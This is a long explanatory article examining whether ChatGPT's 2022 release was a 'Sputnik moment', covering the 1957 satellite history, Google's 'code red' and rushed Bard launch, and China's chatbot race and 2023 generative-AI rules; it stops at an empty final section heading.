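# ChatGPT's Release as a "Sputnik Moment" for AI Companies and Governments

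## What a Sputnik moment is, and who said it of ChatGPT

A Sputnik moment is a rival's public technical success that makes a country or company believe it has fallen behind and mobilise to catch up. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Some observers have applied the term to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google, China's companies and government, and the US Congress all reacted within months, and whether the comparison fits depends a good deal on which of them is meant.

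### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a small metal sphere with a radio transmitter, and amateurs around the world could pick up its beeps. Americans were frightened by the rocket that carried it. The Soviets had tested their first intercontinental ballistic missile in August, and if they could launch a satellite, they could presumably also hit the United States with a warhead. They launched a second Sputnik in November, with the dog Laika on board. In December the Americans tried to launch a satellite on a Navy rocket named Vanguard, which blew up on its launch pad. The United States reached orbit with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik 1, by the dates in The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era*.

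President Eisenhower was calm, at least in public. A few days after the launch, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had some reason to be calm, because the US Army could have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 Wernher von Braun's team had flown a rocket that would probably have reached orbit with a live final stage, and on 8 October 1957 the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, confirmed to Eisenhower that the Army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The administration had not planned to let the Soviets win, but it held the Army's rocket back and gave the job to Vanguard because it wanted a satellite programme that looked scientific and stayed apart from its military missiles. Quarles even saw an advantage in the Soviet launch, because by flying over other countries Sputnik had helped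 establish that space was open to everyone's satellites.

The government's policy of calm did not last. In 1958, Eisenhower argued that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and national security, as Huw Roberts recalls in RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*. That year the government set up NASA and the military research agency now known as DARPA, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

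Part of the response to Sputnik rested on a mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising Eisenhower, warned of this "missile gap". Air Force and CIA analysts then estimated that the Soviets might have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, compared with about forty in the United States.

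This history suggests four tests for a Sputnik moment: there is a public demonstration, a rival gives it, it overturns a belief about who leads, and mobilisation follows. The new belief may be wrong, as the belief in a missile gap was, but mobilisation will still follow. Without a rival, there is only a *focusing event*, the political scientists' term for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the agenda. An oil spill can be a focusing event, but it doesn't start a race between rivals.

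ChatGPT's release, the description of that release as a shock or a race, and the response of companies and governments are separate things. A company that fears losing customers to a better product will react whether or not anybody mentions Sputnik. A politician who wants money for a programme drafted years ago may find the word useful whatever the product does. Most of the evidence about ChatGPT concerns reactions to the product, and evidence that the comparison itself changed anybody's decision is much harder to find.

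### The release

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI trained the model further for conversation using people's rankings of its answers. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", asked for feedback, and warned that it wrote plausible but wrong answers, might fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rephrasing, and sometimes complied with harmful requests. According to reporting that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million within five days. Fortune (2023) reported that by early February some companies were already exploring how to build it into their products. The most famous figure is the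 Swiss bank UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. UBS judged ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The estimate is less certain than its fame suggests, because UBS took it from the analytics firm Similarweb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. In a post of 19 February 2023, Willison put more trust in a press report that cited two people with knowledge of the figures and gave more than 30 million users after two months.

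By either figure, few software products have had a public demonstration as large as ChatGPT's release. The underlying technology predated the reaction to it. ChatGPT came from a series of models that had finished training in early 2022, much as Soviet rocketry had existed before October 1957 without troubling the American public. According to Willison's summary of the press report, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly because it worried that other companies would upstage it.

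### Who used the phrase

Explicit uses of "Sputnik moment" about ChatGPT between 2022 and 2024 are rare. The clearest is in an online post by a writer on AI risk. The post discusses the argument that some event would set off a calamitous race towards dangerous AI, and suggests that this may already have happened, because OpenAI had pushed Google to take more risk by releasing its GPT models. The writer meant the whole family of models rather than ChatGPT alone, and the party falling behind was another Californian company rather than a government. The phrase could also serve people who wanted to slow AI development down. The same writer suggested that AI safety might get its own Sputnik moment, a crisis that would bring heavy investment in safety research and regulation. One candidate was an experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 possibly lethal molecules in under six hours.

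Journalists and policy people mostly used terms other than "Sputnik moment." In January 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023) placed the chatbot in a contest between the United States and China. Gordon, writing from Hong Kong, had not been able to try it because OpenAI did not offer the service there or in mainland China. "Arms race" is close in meaning to "Sputnik moment" but does not imply surprise, since both sides are already competing and each advance is one of many. *The Generative AI Moment*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group concerned with technological competition, emphasized how quickly people had taken up the technology. The phrase "Generative AI Moment" does not imply that anyone has fallen behind.

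Later writers used stronger terms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of entrepreneurship in China, refers to "the ChatGPT shock". Economists use "shock" for any sudden outside change whose effects they can measure, in this case the creation of new firms, so the word doesn't imply that anyone was frightened. Despite its title and date, Meng's *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023) was written before ChatGPT's release. The journal accepted the essay in September 2021, more than a year before the launch. It examines the politics of AI in China through policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities.

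By 2024 ChatGPT had itself become a standard of comparison. Fortune's *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (2024) took its headline from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. Lee chose that phrase even though his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* had made "Sputnik moment" famous in connection with an earlier AI system. On this record, much of the Sputnik framing of ChatGPT is either a loose paraphrase of "arms race" and "turning point" or hindsight, since the phrase became common in AI only in January 2025, in connection with a Chinese model.

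### Moon landings and iPhones

Some Chinese specialists did compare ChatGPT to an event in the space race, but they chose the 1969 moon landing rather than Sputnik. Jiang's *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI, Chinese experts say* describes a panel on the Chinese portal Sina at which Yuan Jinghui, founder of the start-up OneFlow, and Duan Yitao, chief scientist of the education company Youdao, discussed whether ChatGPT deserved the comparison. Yuan thought it did because of its leap in language ability, which he described as the jewel in the crown of human intelligence. Duan doubted that earlier systems of the kind had contained much real AI.

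Sputnik started the space race, which the moon landing more or less settled. Comparing ChatGPT to Sputnik therefore urges an audience to act, while comparing it to the moon landing expresses admiration for a feat the audience may not be able to repeat soon. The moon landing also suits the Chinese comparison because it was an American achievement, as ChatGPT was. Some of Jiang's experts were less enthusiastic about ChatGPT's practical use, pointing to inaccurate answers and high costs.

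The "iPhone moment" is a commercial analogy. The Star's *Can AI give China the upper hand to surpass the US* repeated the label in June 2023, and *China's AI* (Chang, 2025) credits it to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Apple's phone and its app store gave other people something to build on. Chang's example is ByteDance, which Zhang Yiming founded in Beijing in 2012 with $300,000 and which later produced TikTok. Under this analogy, a Chinese developer has no reason to be alarmed by an American invention and might get rich from it. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar comparison in a call with analysts, likening AI to the arrival of the internet and smartphones (Fortune, 2023).

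Chang, who has long worked in China's AI industry, does not think the iPhone analogy held up. Phones made things cheap for consumers, and the infrastructure was ready when they came. Large models need expensive chips and cloud computing, and they sell mainly to businesses. Chinese developers who had hoped for a second golden age of start-ups found a price war and layoffs instead. Chang's objection is about profits, and it would hardly occur to someone comparing ChatGPT to Sputnik, since the satellite earned no money.

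### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Kai-Fu Lee had written about AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. About 280 million people in China watched, according to SRS Networks' *AI Superpower-China Competing with the US*. That source is a company web page that appears to condense a newspaper newsletter, so the figure may be unreliable. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese prodigy Ke Jie, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI research by 2030.

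Ke Jie's match had the public demonstration, the foreign rival and the mobilisation of a Sputnik moment. It is less clear that many people in China had believed before the match that their country led in AI. The national plan came two months later, which is a short time to write one, so officials had probably started before the match was played. The match may have made the plan more urgent and drawn attention to it, but people usually mean more than that when they call something a Sputnik moment.

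In the United States the phrase now refers mainly to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. An opinion piece in The Hill had already called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" in 2024, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spread the words in a post of 26 January 2025, which Hetzner (2025) reported the next day in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January. DeepSeek challenged the conventional wisdom, described in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, that Washington had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because American firms could afford so much computing power. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought this assumption now looked like hubris. He considered the episode in some ways bigger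 than Sputnik, since few people in 1957 had thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one.

In the RUSI commentary, Roberts rejects the label. He accepts that the models were impressive and that the market panicked, with American technology stocks losing $1 trillion in a single day. But the widely reported training cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model left out hardware, labour and experiments. DeepSeek had bought its Nvidia chips before US export controls covered them, and its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, could copy the rest from its published models, and had more computing power to run those models. Roberts argues that a genuine Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, which it had not done. He thinks this could happen in two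 ways. China might put cheap AI to better use across its economy, or its scientists might succeed with a different approach, such as brain-inspired AI, while American firms kept building bigger models.

His facts about DeepSeek are persuasive, but the events of 1957 only partly meet his standard. The Soviets reached orbit first and successfully tested an ICBM fifteen months before the Americans did. But the US Army could have reached orbit before them, and the large Soviet missile force that Americans feared had not appeared by 1961. It seems better to count DeepSeek as having shaken a belief, and then to ask separately whether the new belief was true. DeepSeek does less well on the test of mobilisation. The most obvious candidate for an American response, the $500 billion Stargate plan for AI infrastructure, became public days before Andreessen's post and the fall in the market, so it cannot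 have been a response to them. Roberts's first scenario has a different problem, which he partly concedes. A productivity gap that policymakers notice only over years might do the United States far more harm than a satellite, but it would have no single date for people to remember.

In both cases the demonstration came from abroad, whereas ChatGPT came from San Francisco. The comparison still fits China, where OpenAI was a foreign company, and Google, whose management declared a "code red" over a competitor's product, as Grant and Metz reported. It fits poorly for the members of Congress who held hearings on AI in 2023, because ChatGPT was American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is in practice a race between predominantly American companies. Anyone in Washington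 who wanted to treat ChatGPT as a Sputnik had to name a foreign rival, usually by arguing that China would soon catch up.

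## Google's "code red" and the rush to release chatbots

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) highlighted one executive's remark to the Times that the response to ChatGPT and similar systems would make or break the company.

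### The leaks and the denial

According to an internal memo and an audio recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of several groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Google told its research and trust-and-safety teams to focus on new prototypes and products before a conference in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Some trust-and-safety staff, who normally work to keep abuse and harmful material out of a company's products, were now helping to release new ones.

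A second Times report followed in January. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up daily management in 2019, but in December they attended several meetings on AI products and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine, according to The Decoder's *Google plans chatbot search engine and 20 new AI products*. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Pichai had called them in. A leaked slide presentation showed that Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023.

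In March 2023 Pichai told the Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he had not issued a code red, though other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red". Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* also reports that he confirmed he was pressing teams to move fast and admitted that ChatGPT's reception had surprised him. He denied only that he had issued the code red himself, which does not contradict the substance of the Times story. The story's account of Google's product plan also looks accurate, since in May 2023 Google announced more than 25 products and features that ran on its new language model, PaLM 2.

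### Why Google had not gone first

Google already had the technology to build a chatbot. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and the company had used it in search for years. It also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. In May of that year Google presented a restricted version in an app called AI Test Kitchen, and in late August it let the public sign up to try it. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that LaMDA was in effect ChatGPT, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic". Google had not yet trained a complete version on people's judgements of its answers, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT.

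The novelist Robin Sloan tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out and found it of little use, because after a promising start it kept showing that it "has no idea what's going on", as Sloan told Fortune (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT despite similar faults, but Google had more to lose, because people use Google to check facts and are less forgiving when it invents them than when a start-up's research preview does. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was missing its chance. Pichai and the head of AI research, Jeff Dean, answered that releasing such models too quickly could damage its reputation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Five days after ChatGPT's release, another executive, James Manyika, was still publicly stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" in AI, according to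 Robison (2022), *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*.

Google also had money at stake, because it sells advertisements alongside search results and a chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for them. In the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes an internal Google document about the company's "innovator's dilemma", in which a successful firm keeps improving its profitable product and neglects the one that might replace it. According to the document, Google's measures of success rewarded only small improvements to search, and without dramatic changes the company "may not remain competitive for too long". The passage shows that people inside Google saw the problem, but the government chose it to win a case, and it is weaker evidence of how much the problem had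 held LaMDA back.

The threat to search, like the Cold War missile gap, was smaller than it looked in December 2022. No witness at Google's liability trial in the autumn of 2023 described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, according to the judge's later ruling on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). That is telling, because a company accused of monopoly has every reason to point to a dangerous new competitor. In September 2025 the judge still found chatbots "not yet close" to replacing search engines. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, but Google's AI summaries had raised its American search queries by 1.5 to 2 per cent. Three years on, the collapse Google had mobilised against had not come. Its search revenue grew 15 per cent in the third quarter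 of 2025, to $56.56 billion, while ChatGPT reached 800 million users, according to the newsletter Big Technology.

### Bing, Bard and Gemini

Google made the first public move on 6 February 2023, when it announced its chatbot, Bard. Pichai (2023) said in *An important next step on our AI journey* that "trusted testers" would get Bard first and the public within weeks, that it ran on a small version of LaMDA, and that Google would test its answers to make sure they met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". The next day, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its search engine Bing with an OpenAI model built in. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

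On the 8th, shortly before a Google event in Paris, Reuters reported a mistake in Bard's promotional video. Bard was asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope, and it said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Bove (2023) pointed out in *A robot's $100 billion error* that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004. A Google spokesperson said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week.

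Press accounts put the loss in Alphabet's market value at $100 billion. Bove also gives figures that imply a loss of only $80 billion, from $1.35 trillion to $1.27 trillion, but the higher figure dates from the week before. The shares fell as much as 9 per cent during the day and closed down 7.68 per cent, according to The National (2023). If Alphabet was worth $1.27 trillion after the fall, it had lost about $106 billion by the close and about $124 billion at the day's lowest point, so the headline figure was roughly right. The headlines were less justified in attributing the whole loss to one wrong answer about a telescope. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) also attributes the fall to the Paris event, which had failed to impress investors already worried about Microsoft.

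Google staff thought the announcement of Bard was rushed and blamed Pichai, according to Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023). Bard opened to the public on 21 March, with a waiting list, in the United States and Britain. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong", and *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that one early tester got Bard to call Google a monopoly and ask the government to break it up.

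Google made a larger change on 20 April, when it merged its two main AI laboratories. It had built Google Brain in-house in California. DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo, had kept considerable independence since Google bought it in 2014. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, began developing a new family of models, Gemini, which Google unveiled in December 2023. Two months later, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini.

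### Whether safety suffered

The best evidence that Google loosened its standards is a slide presentation that the Times reported on in January. It described a "green lane" in which the employees who review products for fairness and ethics would approve AI projects more quickly. Teams building AI would do some of their own reviewing, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a chatbot in search. For other products, the company would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. SiliconANGLE noted that the Times had reported in December that Google might give early prototypes with lower safety standards to a limited number of users, along with a warning. In response to the January report, Google said it continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

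In April 2023, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg used internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google employees to describe how the new approach had worked in practice. Before Bard's launch, one tester had called it a pathological liar, and another had reported that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Members of the responsible-innovation team judged that Bard was not ready, but the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai responded that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers was acceptable. Google said it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

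The two accounts are compatible. Google kept some precautions, including the small model, the waiting list and the outside testers, but it accepted more risk by launching Bard over its reviewers' objections. It is less clear whether this hurt anyone. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate soon found that they could easily get Bard to produce misinformation, according to Fortune (2023). In 2024, Google was embarrassed again when its products generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis and a search summary that recommended eating rocks. These were failures of quality as much as of safety, and nobody has shown that a few more months of review would have caught them. Big Technology found that in 2025 Google worked faster and made fewer such mistakes, which insiders credited to Pichai's anger over the pictures and to a reorganisation.

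OpenAI had also rushed. According to Kevin Roose in the Times, its staff were preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, when managers worried about rivals told them in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within about two weeks. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Google then loosened its reviews to catch up with ChatGPT. Both companies were reacting to competitors, and neither had much reason at that point to think about China.

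### What Google would have done anyway

At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. If so, the code red changed the timing very little, since Bard opened 111 days after ChatGPT. But on Cheeky Pint six months later, Pichai said Google would have launched "nine months later or something like that". Counted from ChatGPT's release, that is the end of August 2023, which would mean the code red brought Google's chatbot forward by about five months.

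The longer estimate is easier to believe. A chief executive whose rival released first has an interest in saying his own company was almost ready, and in December 2022 Google's leaders were telling staff why they should wait. WIRED, which spoke to more than 50 current and former employees, later reported that Google then gave Sissie Hsiao, the manager in charge of Bard, 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. A company about to launch its own chatbot would hardly have needed such a deadline. Hsiao recalled the demand as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz's summary of the WIRED article.

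ChatGPT's release probably changed Google's caution more than its timing. NDTV reported that Pichai explained the delay by saying LaMDA had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". That judgement depended on what the public would accept as well as on the model's quality, and ChatGPT showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. Pichai says he was excited at the time because he "knew the window had shifted". A few months later, Google released a weak model with a warning attached, which it had not been willing to do before.

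Google was already building large language models before ChatGPT, and the direction of its research stayed much the same afterwards, but its organisation changed. It might eventually have merged Google Brain and DeepMind anyway, but it had kept them separate for nine years and merged them within five months of ChatGPT's release.

Google's case passes the four tests fairly well, and Pichai conceded on Cheeky Pint that the company had been behind in the most capable language models. But Google feared for its search business, and that fear explains its reaction without the Sputnik comparison. Pichai himself compares the episode to the rise of YouTube, which overtook Google's own video service, and Instagram, which surprised Facebook. In both cases the larger company bought the newcomer. Google could hardly have bought OpenAI in 2022, because Microsoft had already invested in it and the Justice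 Department was suing Google over search.

### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, Google's progress alarmed OpenAI. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to enthusiastic reviews. A week later, according to Fortune (2025), Alphabet's market value was up nearly $1 trillion since mid-October, helped by an investment from Warren Buffett, while shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, had fallen to a two-month low on worries about Gemini. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a code red. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that people could improve ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported.

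Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) observes that public opinion about who leads shifts with whichever company last released a flashy model, so alarms of this kind may be fairly frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Altman said that day that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared.

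## How Chinese companies and the Chinese government reacted

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that before ChatGPT, many people in the Chinese Communist Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI and was perhaps ahead in some areas. This belief had some basis. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Chinese researchers published more AI papers than researchers in any other country. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the "commanding heights" of AI (Pan, *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*). Some experts also thought China's huge population gave its companies an advantage in data (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*).

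China did not seem to be behind the United States in the number of language models it released. Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, report a count by state research institutes in which each country released 30 models in 2021, and the United States released 37 to China's 28 in 2022. The count did not measure how good the models were, whereas ChatGPT let ordinary people judge quality for themselves.

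OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government reportedly shut down the workarounds that Chinese developers built. ChatGPT therefore could not take customers from Baidu as it might have from Google. Chinese companies were reacting to what an American company had shown to be possible, and to one another, so their reaction was closer than Google's to the American reaction to Sputnik in 1957.

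### Why no Chinese company had built it

The question of why China had not produced ChatGPT troubled the Chinese industry for months. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang reports that Bao Yungang, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, blamed a shortage of visionary leaders, first-rate teams and money. Bao thought OpenAI had gained a lot from changing in 2019 from a non-profit to a company that capped investors' profits at 100 times their stake. He also pointed out that one could ask the same question of Stanford or MIT. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University complained that no Chinese company invested heavily in fundamental research, the step "from 0 to 1".

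Liang's explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI did not invent the transformer either, and engineers in Beijing could read Google's paper on it as easily as those in San Francisco. OpenAI had spent years and a great deal of money making existing ideas work, which is closer to Bao's point.

*Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, attributes the late start to heavy regulation. Regulation did delay the public release of Chinese chatbots in 2023, but it is harder to see how it explains the absence of a Chinese ChatGPT in 2022, before the government had written any rules specifically for generative AI (AI that produces text or images).

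### Baidu and ERNIE Bot

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had been building its ERNIE language models since 2019, according to CFR's *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China*. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes a version with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Baidu's researchers thought that models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, were weaker for learning from plain text alone, so they added a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts. In December 2021, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* compared a larger successor with GPT-3 and several Chinese models on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. Titan beat its predecessor on most of them. Such tests measure how often a model picks the right label, so they didn't capture the ability to hold a conversation that people liked in ChatGPT.

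In February 2023 Baidu's shares rose almost 15 per cent on news that it would soon launch a competitor to ChatGPT. But on 9 March the Wall Street Journal reported that employees were uneasy about the rush and that some had been selling their shares (Zhang, 2023, *Countdown to ERNIE*). Some said they had not had enough time to build a product that worked well, according to ETCentric's *Baidu Rushes Ernie Launch to Meet China’s Chatbot Demand*.

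Robin Li presented ERNIE Bot in Beijing on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He spoke for just over an hour and used slides and recorded videos instead of a live demonstration. In the videos, the bot did calculations, spoke Chinese dialects and wrote a poem. Only people with invitation codes could try it. Li admitted that it was not perfect but said he was launching it "because the market demands it." Baidu's shares fell as much as 10 per cent as he spoke. They closed 6.4 per cent lower, and the company lost about $3 billion in value, according to Taylor (2023) in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*.

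Baidu's shares recovered the day after the launch, after users with codes had begun to post their own tests of ERNIE Bot. One popular blogger found a definite but not enormous gap between ERNIE Bot and Microsoft's Bing. *Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot* (Baptista and Xue, 2023) reports that the shares rose 15.7 per cent during the day's trading. They closed up 13.8 per cent, about 6.5 per cent above their price before the launch, according to *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot* (Liu, 2023).

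Li said ERNIE Bot was "not a tool of confrontation between China and the United States", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. He also said that Google and Facebook had nothing at the same level. Google opened Bard to the public five days after ERNIE Bot's launch.

Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* describes tests in which ERNIE Bot handled Chinese well but made factual errors and avoided political questions. Gordon tells of a user who asked ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot for the best age for a woman to marry. ChatGPT answered that it depended on the person, while ERNIE Bot's answer was between 20 and 25, after which a woman's value would fall day by day. By July, ERNIE Bot gave Gordon a milder answer. According to Fortune (2023), Baidu had claimed in June that its model beat GPT-4 at several tasks in Chinese, citing a test by a state newspaper.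 In October, Li said that a new version, ERNIE 4.0, was as good as GPT-4 in general.

The public could not use ERNIE Bot freely until 31 August, nine months after ChatGPT's release. On that day Baidu, SenseTime and the start-ups Zhipu and Baichuan all dropped their "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels, according to Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*. Internet Retailing's *China lets Baidu, others launch ChatGPT-like bots to public* explains that the government had until then allowed only small public tests. The wait was a technical as well as a commercial disadvantage, because OpenAI had been getting user feedback since the previous November. DW's *China* (2023) quotes Li's hope that "massive" feedback would help Baidu improve the bot quickly.

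### The war of a hundred models

Other Chinese companies announced plans within weeks of one another. By mid-February 2023, the online retailer JD had promised a ChatJD for business customers, and the security company Qihoo 360 had promised to demonstrate its own tool "as soon as possible", while admitting that it was worse than ChatGPT. SenseTime launched SenseChat on 10 April. The next day, Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen, whose name means "truth from a thousand questions", according to DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival* (2023). Alibaba, like Baidu, had been researching large language models since 2019, according to China Daily.

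iFlytek, a partly state-owned company that specialises in speech recognition, shows the effect of ChatGPT more clearly. In February it had no product of that type, by CFR's account. On 6 May it launched one, SparkDesk, and its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, promised that it would surpass ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English by October, according to TechNode (2023). "We need to do our best to learn from ChatGPT," Liu said in Global Times' *China's iFlytek launches AI-generative language model SparkDesk to rival ChatGPT*.

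Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites a consultancy's count of some 130 Chinese models released between 2019 and July 2023. Of these, 64 came out in the first seven months of 2023. About half were older, so ChatGPT's release can't explain all of them. But Chinese organisations released more than twice as many models in those seven months as in the whole of 2022, if the two counts are comparable.

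A Tencent executive called this a "war of a hundred models", according to BusinessWorld, and in September investors were already expecting a shakeout. Most of the models were too similar, and few of their makers had found a way to earn money from them. Li later said that the competition had wasted a huge amount of resources, especially computing power, according to the China Media Project. Chinese companies had particular reason to conserve computing power because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

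### The rules of 2023

At first, the government encouraged the companies. *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023) reports that officials and delegates discussed how to help Chinese firms build language models at the March 2023 annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The city of Beijing promised full support for products like ChatGPT. It then drafted a policy that offered companies state-funded computing power and asked the big cloud providers to pool their machines for universities and smaller firms, according to Flanders-China. In the draft, the city also acknowledged that there was too little good Chinese text to train on.

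The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took a harder line. On 11 April, the day of Alibaba's launch, it published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to undergo a security assessment before offering a service to the public, collect their users' real identities, and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. All generated content would also have to be "true and accurate", which no company could guarantee with a language model.

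According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars held roundtables and published proposals for changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, dated 10 July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The requirement on training data became weaker. Article 7 of the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), required companies to "be able to ensure" that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which nobody can guarantee for billions of web pages. The final version, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires them only to "employ effective measures" to improve these qualities, so a company can comply by showing that it tried.

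The final rules also exempted research and any system not offered to the public, and dropped the deadline for retraining. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists further deletions, but some of these mattered less than they seem to. The draft's requirement for real identities was removed, but the Cybersecurity Law, which the draft had cited for it, was still in force. The deleted fine was at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a small sum for Baidu, and regulators could still suspend a service. According to the Library of Congress, companies were no longer responsible for the legitimacy of their data's sources, yet Article 7 still requires data with "lawful sources". Chatbots also still had to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion still needed a security assessment.

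The rules took effect on 15 August, and the first approvals came two weeks later. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) names eight companies and institutes in the first batch. The approved list later grew to 117.

### How much of this was due to ChatGPT

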